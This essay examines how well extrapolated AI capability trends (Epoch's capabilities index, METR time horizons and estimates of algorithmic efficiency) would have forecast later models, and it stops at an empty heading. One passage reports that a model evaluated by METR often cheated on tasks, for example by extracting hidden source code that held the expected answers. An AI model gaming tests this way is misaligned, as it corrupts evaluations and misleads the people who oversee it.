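Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show whether a trend continued through a major change in training methods. Capability indices and time horizons each cover several years on one scale, including the months before and after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. They are therefore well suited to backtesting extrapolations across a suspected break in the trend.

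### How the two measures work

The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on an equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. If α is 2, a model with C one unit above D scores 88%. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the method does not force the index to rise steadily over time.

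Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks, and by September 2026 it was using 59 to score 264 models. It takes each model's best result on each benchmark and drops models with fewer than four results.

METR's time horizon comes from a set of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR (2026) explains, each model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled human time t:

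p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 would pass 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR fits h and β separately for each model, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

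### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested trend models on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code

It fitted eight curves to each.

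| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Global line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break where BIC favours it | Constant between breaks |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Speeds up |
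| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speeds up ever faster |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For time horizons, these formulas apply to the logarithm. The global line therefore represents exponential growth in the time horizon itself, and every curve below the piecewise line represents faster than exponential growth.

Epoch AI used a window that expanded by one observation at a time. The first forecast origins were January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI calculated RMSE for the next observation alone and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having preselected six months as the main horizon. Because the six-month score includes all observations up to six months ahead, the typical forecast in it looks only about three months ahead.

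The choice of models can also affect the result, so Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. One included only models that set a record at release, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a straight line to the next. The straight line prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions.

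Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts for the capabilities index, time horizons and mathematics. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single line fitted to all models gave the best forecasts.

Epoch AI then checked how much each ranking depended on a few data points. It dropped one observation at a time, or one contiguous tenth of the data for daily values, and ranked the curves again. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 observations or fewer, beating it once was enough. Several faster-than-linear curves did well on each of the three measures, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but that the data could not determine the growth rate.

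The three results are not fully independent. The September 2026 version of the capabilities index includes METR's time horizons, as well as mathematics benchmarks that are also used in the mathematics index. All three measures are also weighted towards tasks that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, works best on such tasks.

WeirdML V2 may differ because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not emphasised in training. Or the test may have missed a break, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models.

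### Was the split chosen with hindsight?

Epoch AI chose its eight curves in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had raised scores. An expanding window keeps later data out of each fit, but the choice of curves could still reflect later knowledge. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a line to, so the split can only have gained its advantage at later forecast origins, after several had come out. The study appeared 19 months after o1-preview, which leaves room for about three non-overlapping six-month forecasts.

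This objection weakens the case for the split more than it weakens the finding of acceleration. Fitting a quadratic or a power law doesn't require knowing what a reasoning model is, and several such curves also forecast well. The split also had support from outside the data, because a forecaster could have known by early 2025 that developers had changed how they trained models. The label is still imprecise, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because developers also increased reinforcement learning and the computation used for answering in the same few months.

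Once nearly every record-setting model is a reasoning model, the trend line for non-reasoning models no longer affects forecasts of the frontier. Fitting the two groups separately then amounts to discarding the data from before the break, which reduces bias if the trend has changed but makes the forecast noisier.

Six frontier models with published METR time horizons allow a rough check of the trend as of August 2025, just after GPT-5's release. A line through all six (two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5) gives a doubling time of 133 days. A line through only the last three, which are the reasoning models, gives 95 days.

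| Model | Single line | Reasoning models only | METR's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 265 minutes | 504 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 388 minutes | 859 minutes | 719 minutes |

The single line predicted Opus 4.5 better, and the reasoning line predicted Opus 4.6 better. Across both models, the RMSE was 0.66 doublings for the single line and 0.50 for the reasoning line. This check leaves out o1-preview, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two outcomes are too few to choose between the curves. The check does show that a forecaster using the split in real time would have had a very uncertain slope.

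### The index trend on later models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* included a forecast. The frontier had risen by 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and extending that rate from GPT-5 gave a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. To make the number easier to interpret, the researchers fitted a conversion to METR's time horizons, in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

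Capability growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 converts to a time horizon of 181 minutes. Extending the trend from there gives 332 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 498 minutes for Opus 4.6. METR measured 320 and 719 minutes, so the first forecast was almost exact and the second was half a doubling too low. The test is indirect, because an error could come from either the trend or the conversion, and the conversion used METR's older estimates. The test also covers only six months.

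METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a longer period and uses Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's overall estimate that progress had been about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

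A forecaster who extended Anthropic's earlier trend from October 2025 would have underestimated capabilities a year later by nearly a year of progress at the old rate. Most of the period covered by that trend came after o1-preview, so adding a break in the trend for the arrival of reasoning models would not have been enough to correct the forecast.

The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

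The size and form of the change depend on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7, and METR attributed its own higher figure to newer models that were still unreleased. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A single jump and faster growth lead to very different forecasts, and most of the data that might distinguish them are private.

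### Testing the seven-month doubling

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or every 207 days. Its newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, with a time horizon of about an hour. A forecast for a model released d days later is

60 × 2^(d/207) minutes

The table compares this with METR's later estimates. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are from January 2026, when METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task set. The figure for Opus 4.6 is from March 2026, and its interval is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

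| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 | 214 | 117–480 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 | 320 | 170–729 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 191 | 719 | 318–3,960 | 1.9 |

All three forecasts were too low, and each fell below METR's 95% interval. An error of 1.9 doublings is a factor of 3.8. On the seven-month trend, a model as capable as Opus 4.6 would have arrived about 13 months later than Opus 4.6 did.

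Restarting the forecast from later models shows when the errors arose. A forecast from GPT-5's measured value gives 308 minutes for Opus 4.5, almost exactly right. A forecast from Opus 4.5 gives 409 minutes for Opus 4.6, 0.8 doublings too low. Nearly all of the total error therefore arose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 and between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With so few models, two unusually strong releases can't be distinguished from a steeper slope.

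The test also depends heavily on one anchor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's interval for that model's time horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and an error in the estimate shifts all three forecasts in the same direction. If the measurement errors for different models were independent, the three misses would be only 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 standard errors. The true figures are probably somewhat larger because, as one of the METR paper's main authors points out, models attempt the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

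The choice between METR's earlier and later estimates matters even more for GPT-5. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 138 minutes, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes. With those estimates, the forecast for GPT-5 was too low by only 0.5 doublings, half the error in the table, while the forecast for Opus 4.5 was still off by 1.0 doublings. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes and described it as on trend. Part of the apparent break therefore appeared only in January 2026, when METR changed its tasks.

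The original paper also noted faster growth in recent data, so a forecaster in March 2025 could reasonably have assumed a doubling time of four months instead of seven. The errors would then have been 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 doublings.

Ajeya Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for faster recent growth and set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, which the seven-month doubling trend from Opus 4.5 would have reached in late July. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative, although she did not take METR's exact figure literally.

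### Exponential, faster than exponential or S-shaped

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defends the exponential trend. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line through the untransformed time horizons or a hyperbolic curve. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one the data can't show where the curve would level off.

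*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes how much can be concluded from the data. METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but the reanalysis gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on its length. It uses Bayesian methods to estimate the task difficulties, the models' abilities and the trend in ability together. It compares linear, quadratic, power-law and S-curve trends. A linear trend in ability again means exponential growth in the time horizon.

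All four fit version 1.1 of the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely, as these average dates for reaching two time horizons show.

| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
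| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The intervals are probably too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. It also compares the four curves using ELPD-LOO, a leave-one-out score, so similar scores don't mean the curves would have forecast equally well.

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour the line or a power law that bends only slightly. When the reanalysis added the older models, the scores still differed very little. It also found that one smooth curve does not easily fit a bend in the combined data. Its author considered fitting a line with a break around o1 but did not try it. That kind of curve did best in Epoch AI's study.

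*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, makes the case for an S-curve. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's values for 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The sigmoid placed the inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

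That comparison favours the sigmoid for two reasons. Ge and colleagues calculated the errors on the data used for fitting, where the sigmoid's extra parameter helps it match more closely. They also measured the errors in minutes, and their sigmoid was fitted to minimize errors in minutes, while METR's curve was fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, models with time horizons of a few seconds or minutes have almost no influence, so the fit depends mainly on the newest few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they want to show a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not to forecast.

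The sigmoid can still be scored as if it were a forecast. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this fit placed in June 2025. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes in June and its ceiling at roughly 200. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR estimated it at 289 minutes on the same version of the tasks, with an interval that included 200. Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes on the newer tasks, and the low end of its interval, 318, is also well above the ceiling. The newer tasks raised some estimates, by as much as 55% for GPT-5, but a ceiling 55% higher would still be less than half of 719.

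Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that is harder to reject. It multiplies the ability of the underlying language model by a gain from reasoning, with each following its own sigmoid. Growth can then look exponential as long as a new technology starts to improve rapidly when an old one levels off. They estimated inflection points of November 2024 for the underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning.

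This model stays close to METR's original exponential curve until July 2026, so it also forecast far too short a time horizon for Opus 4.6. After that date, it predicts a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives. *METR Time Horizons*, another online post, expects a milder slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning can't keep growing so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of training compute. Checking either prediction requires reliable time-horizon measurements from mid-2026 onwards, which METR's existing tasks could not provide.

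### Why newer time horizons are hard to score

METR's January 2026 revision of its time-horizon estimates increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a human eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for newer models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since 2024. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks, which probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers them an improvement, but if a forecast is made on the old tasks and scored on the new ones, its score will partly reflect the difference between them.

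In March 2026, METR removed a mistaken penalty from its curve-fitting procedure. The penalty grew with β² and made every fitted curve too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and the task set has too few very long tasks to correct this. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the tests above are from before the correction, which could have reduced their errors by up to 0.3 doublings.

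Other choices affect the estimates for the strongest models just as much. METR recalculated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 under several assumptions, and the last column below compares the seven-month forecast of 191 minutes with each result.

| Calculation | Opus 4.6 time horizon | Forecast too low by (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min | 1.9 |
| Assuming success on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | 1.5 |
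| Adjusting for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1.3 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 1.2 |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 0.7 |

Assuming that the model succeeds on the easy tasks improves its results but lowers its time horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve fitted by the standard method shallower, and removing them makes it steeper. The noise adjustment is very uncertain. The forecast's error remains under each of these alternatives, but its size depends on decisions that nobody had specified when the forecast was made.

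Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others. No task took longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Most of the range in Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 is above 16 hours.

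Models can also pass tasks by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated three time horizons, each treating these attempts differently. The table compares them with forecasts from two trends, both starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. A doubling every 207 days gives 5.1 hours for late June 2026, and one every 131 days gives 13.2 hours. Positive errors mean the forecast was too low.

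| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Error of the 207-day trend (doublings) | Error of the 131-day trend (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 | 5–40 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| Discard the attempts | 71 | 13–11,400 | +3.8 | +2.4 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | – | Over +5.7 | Over +4.4 |

The faster trend's prediction was nearly exact if cheating counts as failure, and too low by a factor of more than 20 if it counts as success. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That judgment may well be right, but it relies partly on the trend, so a forecaster can't use it as a test of the trend.

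METR has since moved to other tests. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities still follow an exponential trend, which is evidence against a general plateau, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful.

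Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated time horizons also overstate what models can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, which show that the length of task models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The two series measure different work, so the slower growth doesn't show that the trend on METR's tasks has broken. To score a 2025 forecast on the newest tasks, a forecaster would need METR's results for older models on those tasks, because the January revision showed that new tasks alone can change the slope.

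## Algorithmic efficiency, a trend that is not observed directly

Analysts have to infer algorithmic efficiency, whereas METR can measure a time horizon. They observe models' training compute, training data, release dates and performance, estimate how much of the improvement in performance compute would explain, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain. A forecaster can check a predicted benchmark score against the actual score, but can check a predicted efficiency gain only against another estimate that rests on similar assumptions.

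### The effective-compute model

Effective compute is actual training compute F multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, then after t years

effective compute = F × e^(gt)

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the reference year has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It should perform as well as a reference-year model trained with nine times as much compute.

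Estimating g requires a rule that links compute to performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses

C = k ln F + b

where C is the model's score on the capability index, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If capability rises by ΔC a year while compute grows by a factor G, then b must rise by ΔC − k ln G. Dividing by k converts this rise into compute, so efficiency grows each year by a factor of

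e^(ΔC/k) / G

Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in k causes a large error in the result. The table uses the study's capability growth of 0.55 units a year and an assumed compute growth of 4.5x a year.

| k | Efficiency growth per year | Capability growth per year if compute keeps growing 4.5x | Capability growth per year if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.5x | 0.55 | 0.25 |
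| 0.168 | 5.9x | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 | 22x | 0.55 | 0.37 |

All three rows give the same capability forecast as long as compute grows at its old rate. A backtest of capability therefore can't show which efficiency trend is right until compute growth changes.

### How Ho and colleagues chose their model

The best-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured performance by loss, the model's error at predicting text, and gave model size and training data separate terms:

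L = (A / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−qt)

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is the date in years. The scaling exponents α and β set how quickly loss falls as N and D grow, while p and q set how quickly it falls with time. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows at the rate

g = p/α + q/β

The scaling exponents are in the denominators, so if both were estimated at half their true values and p and q stayed the same, g would double, and growth of 3x a year would become 9x.

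The data were the losses of about 230 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on three standard collections of text. Ho and colleagues tried 15 main versions of the equation, each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. They compared these 90 combinations, and a few simpler equations, by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each model's loss from a curve fitted to all the others. The table shows the lowest error for some of the equations.

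| Equation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Constant efficiency growth (chosen) | 0.0486 |
| Constant growth at a different rate on each text collection | 0.0485 |
| Constant growth plus gradually changing exponents | 0.0486 |
| Constant growth, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.0500 |
| Changing exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 |
| Total compute in place of size and data | 0.720 |

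The chosen equation has two fewer parameters than the one with the lowest error and yields a single rate. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is efficiency growth of 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.4x.

Cross-validation ruled out some equations. The compute-only version had a scaling exponent of 0.004, which made efficiency appear to double every one to five months, and its predictions were by far the worst. But the test could not distinguish constant growth from growth with changing exponents, and the two can give different forecasts at larger scales.

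None of these tests used only earlier models to predict later ones. When Ho and colleagues held out a model from 2019, they fitted the curve to models from as late as 2023. The fit could also include two other models from the same paper as the held-out model, and the errors for models from the same paper had a correlation of about 0.45. In a separate check for a break in the trend, they estimated growth before and after cutoff years from 2016 to 2020. Growth was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they warned that the check had little statistical power.

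A forecaster could test the equation by fitting it to models published before 2020 and predicting the losses of later models from their size, data and date. But these predictions can be accurate even if the equation is wrong about how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods.

That division is also open to selection bias. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers may choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also use more compute, some of the gains from methods are counted as gains from compute, and estimated efficiency growth is too low. If they use less compute, the estimate is too high.

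### Why the estimates run from 3x to 60x

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6x a year for the growth in algorithmic efficiency. The estimate depends on the value of k, which the researchers estimated from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations gave 5x and 4x a year, and the third gave 20x. Including the uncertainty in each, the range is 1x to 50x. The researchers also ran one test forward in time, in which a line fitted to capability up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capability over the following year. Because the test measured capability, it provides little evidence about the 6x estimate for algorithmic efficiency.

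A higher estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The method needs no scaling exponent:

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks.
2. List the models that reached this score with less training compute than any earlier model that had reached it.
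3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.
4. Repeat for other scores and average the slopes.

The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold because each line was fitted to only two to eight models.

Errors in the compute estimates also bias this method, because a model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to set a record. If ten models are equally efficient and their compute estimates have independent errors of 0.29 orders of magnitude, the lowest estimate is too low by a factor of 2.8 on average. As more models reach a given score, the record therefore falls even if methods don't improve. An early version of the analysis gave about 200x a year because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong.

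Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates for pre-training that range from 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author, who also co-wrote both the 3x and 6x studies, gives a best guess of 10x a year, including post-training.

| Source | Performance held fixed | Efficiency growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text, pre-training only | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.4x |
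| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability index | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | Capability in general | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Artificial Analysis index | 16x or 60x | 2x to 200x, around a best guess of 20x |

The estimates differ partly because they define progress differently. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training, while benchmark scores also reflect improvements in post-training. The MIRI estimate measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The 6x study left out distilled models because it was meant to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and distillation also relies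 on compute used to train another model.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out another ambiguity. Algorithmic progress from 2020 to 2024 could mean how many times more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or how many times less compute 2024 methods need to match a 2020 model. The two figures are equal only if the new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

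Other differences come from the method. The 16x and 60x figures are the median and the weighted average of the same slopes. When the researcher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which had used unusually large amounts of compute, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The study that produced the 6x estimate also fitted lines at fixed capability levels, which gave a median of about 10x and a range of 2x to 400x, but it considered this approach less reliable than its main one.

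### One steady rate or a few large gains

Assuming a constant rate also means assuming that new methods save the same proportion of compute for small and large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models with the LSTM design, which was common before 2017, and the transformer design that replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

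They extrapolated this widening gap to the compute of 2023 and combined it with other improvements:

- moving from LSTMs to early transformers: 352x
- training smaller models on more data for the same compute: 3.7x
- all the other improvements they counted: 2.6x

Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360x from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1x a year. The first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at 7x, about a fifth of all progress, also on a logarithmic scale. In the equation they used, that gain hardly changes with compute.

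If the efficiency gain over an old design is proportional to F^q, where F is compute, it keeps growing as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow 63% a year while compute grows 4.1x a year, which implies a q of about 0.35. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same models would have a constant 2x advantage, so their efficiency growth would be zero.

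A slowdown in compute growth would then also slow efficiency growth. If compute growth fell from 4.1x to 2x a year, the gain over LSTMs would grow 2^0.35 = 1.27x a year instead of 1.63x. After five years, a forecaster who assumed a constant 1.63x would overestimate effective compute by a factor of 3.5, even with a perfect forecast of actual compute. In a similar comparison based on an earlier version of the paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that a total gain of 21,400x shrinks to 155x for a developer whose compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

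*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats these experiments as conclusive evidence against a constant multiplier. That seems too strong, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the result for 2023 extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better training data than by scale.

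The economics paper itself suggests another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work at a fixed scale, so efficiency growth might not fall to zero. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, keeps a single effective-compute number as a useful simplification but acknowledges that it hides differences between scales.

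Concentrated gains are a problem for forecasters even if the exact figures are wrong. A rate fitted to 2012–2023 includes the arrival of the transformer, so extending it assumes that future innovations will bring similar gains at a similar pace. One such innovation in 11 years is not enough to estimate how often they occur.

### A test that is possible

Although no one can observe efficiency, one of its consequences is measurable, namely the compute that a later model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A forecaster can test an efficiency trend as follows:

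1. Choose a model and record its training compute and its score on a fixed version of a benchmark or index.
2. Divide its compute by the forecast gain in efficiency.
3. On the target date, find the model that reached the same score with the least compute.
4. Compare the two amounts of compute on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the first model used 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the target date is two years later. If efficiency grows 3x a year, the compute needed falls 9-fold, to 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If it grows 6x a year, the compute needed falls 36-fold, to 1 × 10²³ FLOP. If the most efficient model actually used 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the first forecast was too high by a factor of two and the second too low by a factor of two. The actual reduction would be 18-fold, or about 4.2x a year.

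The two forecasts differ by a factor of four, or 0.60 orders of magnitude. If both models have compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident", the error in their ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.41 orders of magnitude. Even if one of the two rates were exactly right, choosing the forecast closer to the outcome would then pick the wrong one 23% of the time. Averaging over five pairs of models with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation to 0.18, which is enough to tell the rates apart.

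The forecaster should choose several performance targets in advance, because the estimate of algorithmic progress depends on the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that better methods look unimportant when the target is easy, since early models can reach it with a little more compute. When the target is very hard, better methods appear to explain almost all of the progress, because early models might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

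The MIRI data allow a rough backtest of the 3x rate, which Ho and colleagues estimated from models published up to 2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the first model in the data to score at least 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. From then until July 2025, the fitted line for the compute needed to reach that score falls 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold in total. A rate of 3x a year predicts only a 13-fold reduction, so it would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of about 12. Part of this error arises because the measured reduction includes distillation and post-training, while the 3x rate was meant to cover pre-training alone. A rate of 6x predicts a 65-fold reduction, which is closer, but the estimate of that rate is based partly on models released in the same period.

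There are also two real forecasts of this kind. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* starts from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It predicts that by 29 September 2026 the most efficient model with a score of 65 will take about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a 20-fold reduction. A commenter who had criticised the method predicted 3 × 10²³, about a 13-fold reduction.

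| Forecast | Compute needed (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Commenter | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Growth of 3x a year | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Growth of 6x a year | 6.3 × 10²³ | – |

The date has passed, but nobody appears to have published a score for either forecast. An outcome matching 3x a year would fall inside the researcher's interval and just outside the commenter's. Both intervals contain the outcome expected at 6x a year, so this one result might not settle the main disagreement.

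Scoring them fairly requires results on the September 2025 version of the index, and the researcher expected its mix of benchmarks to change. It also requires a rule about the compute used for answering, because reasoning models can reach a given score with less training compute by using more compute on each question. The MIRI analysis counts this as a gain in training efficiency.

Missing compute figures limit this test, as they do for the largest training runs. The lowest public figure is only an upper limit on the true minimum, so it can show that a forecast of the compute needed was too high but not that it was too low.

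### Why prices are a poor substitute

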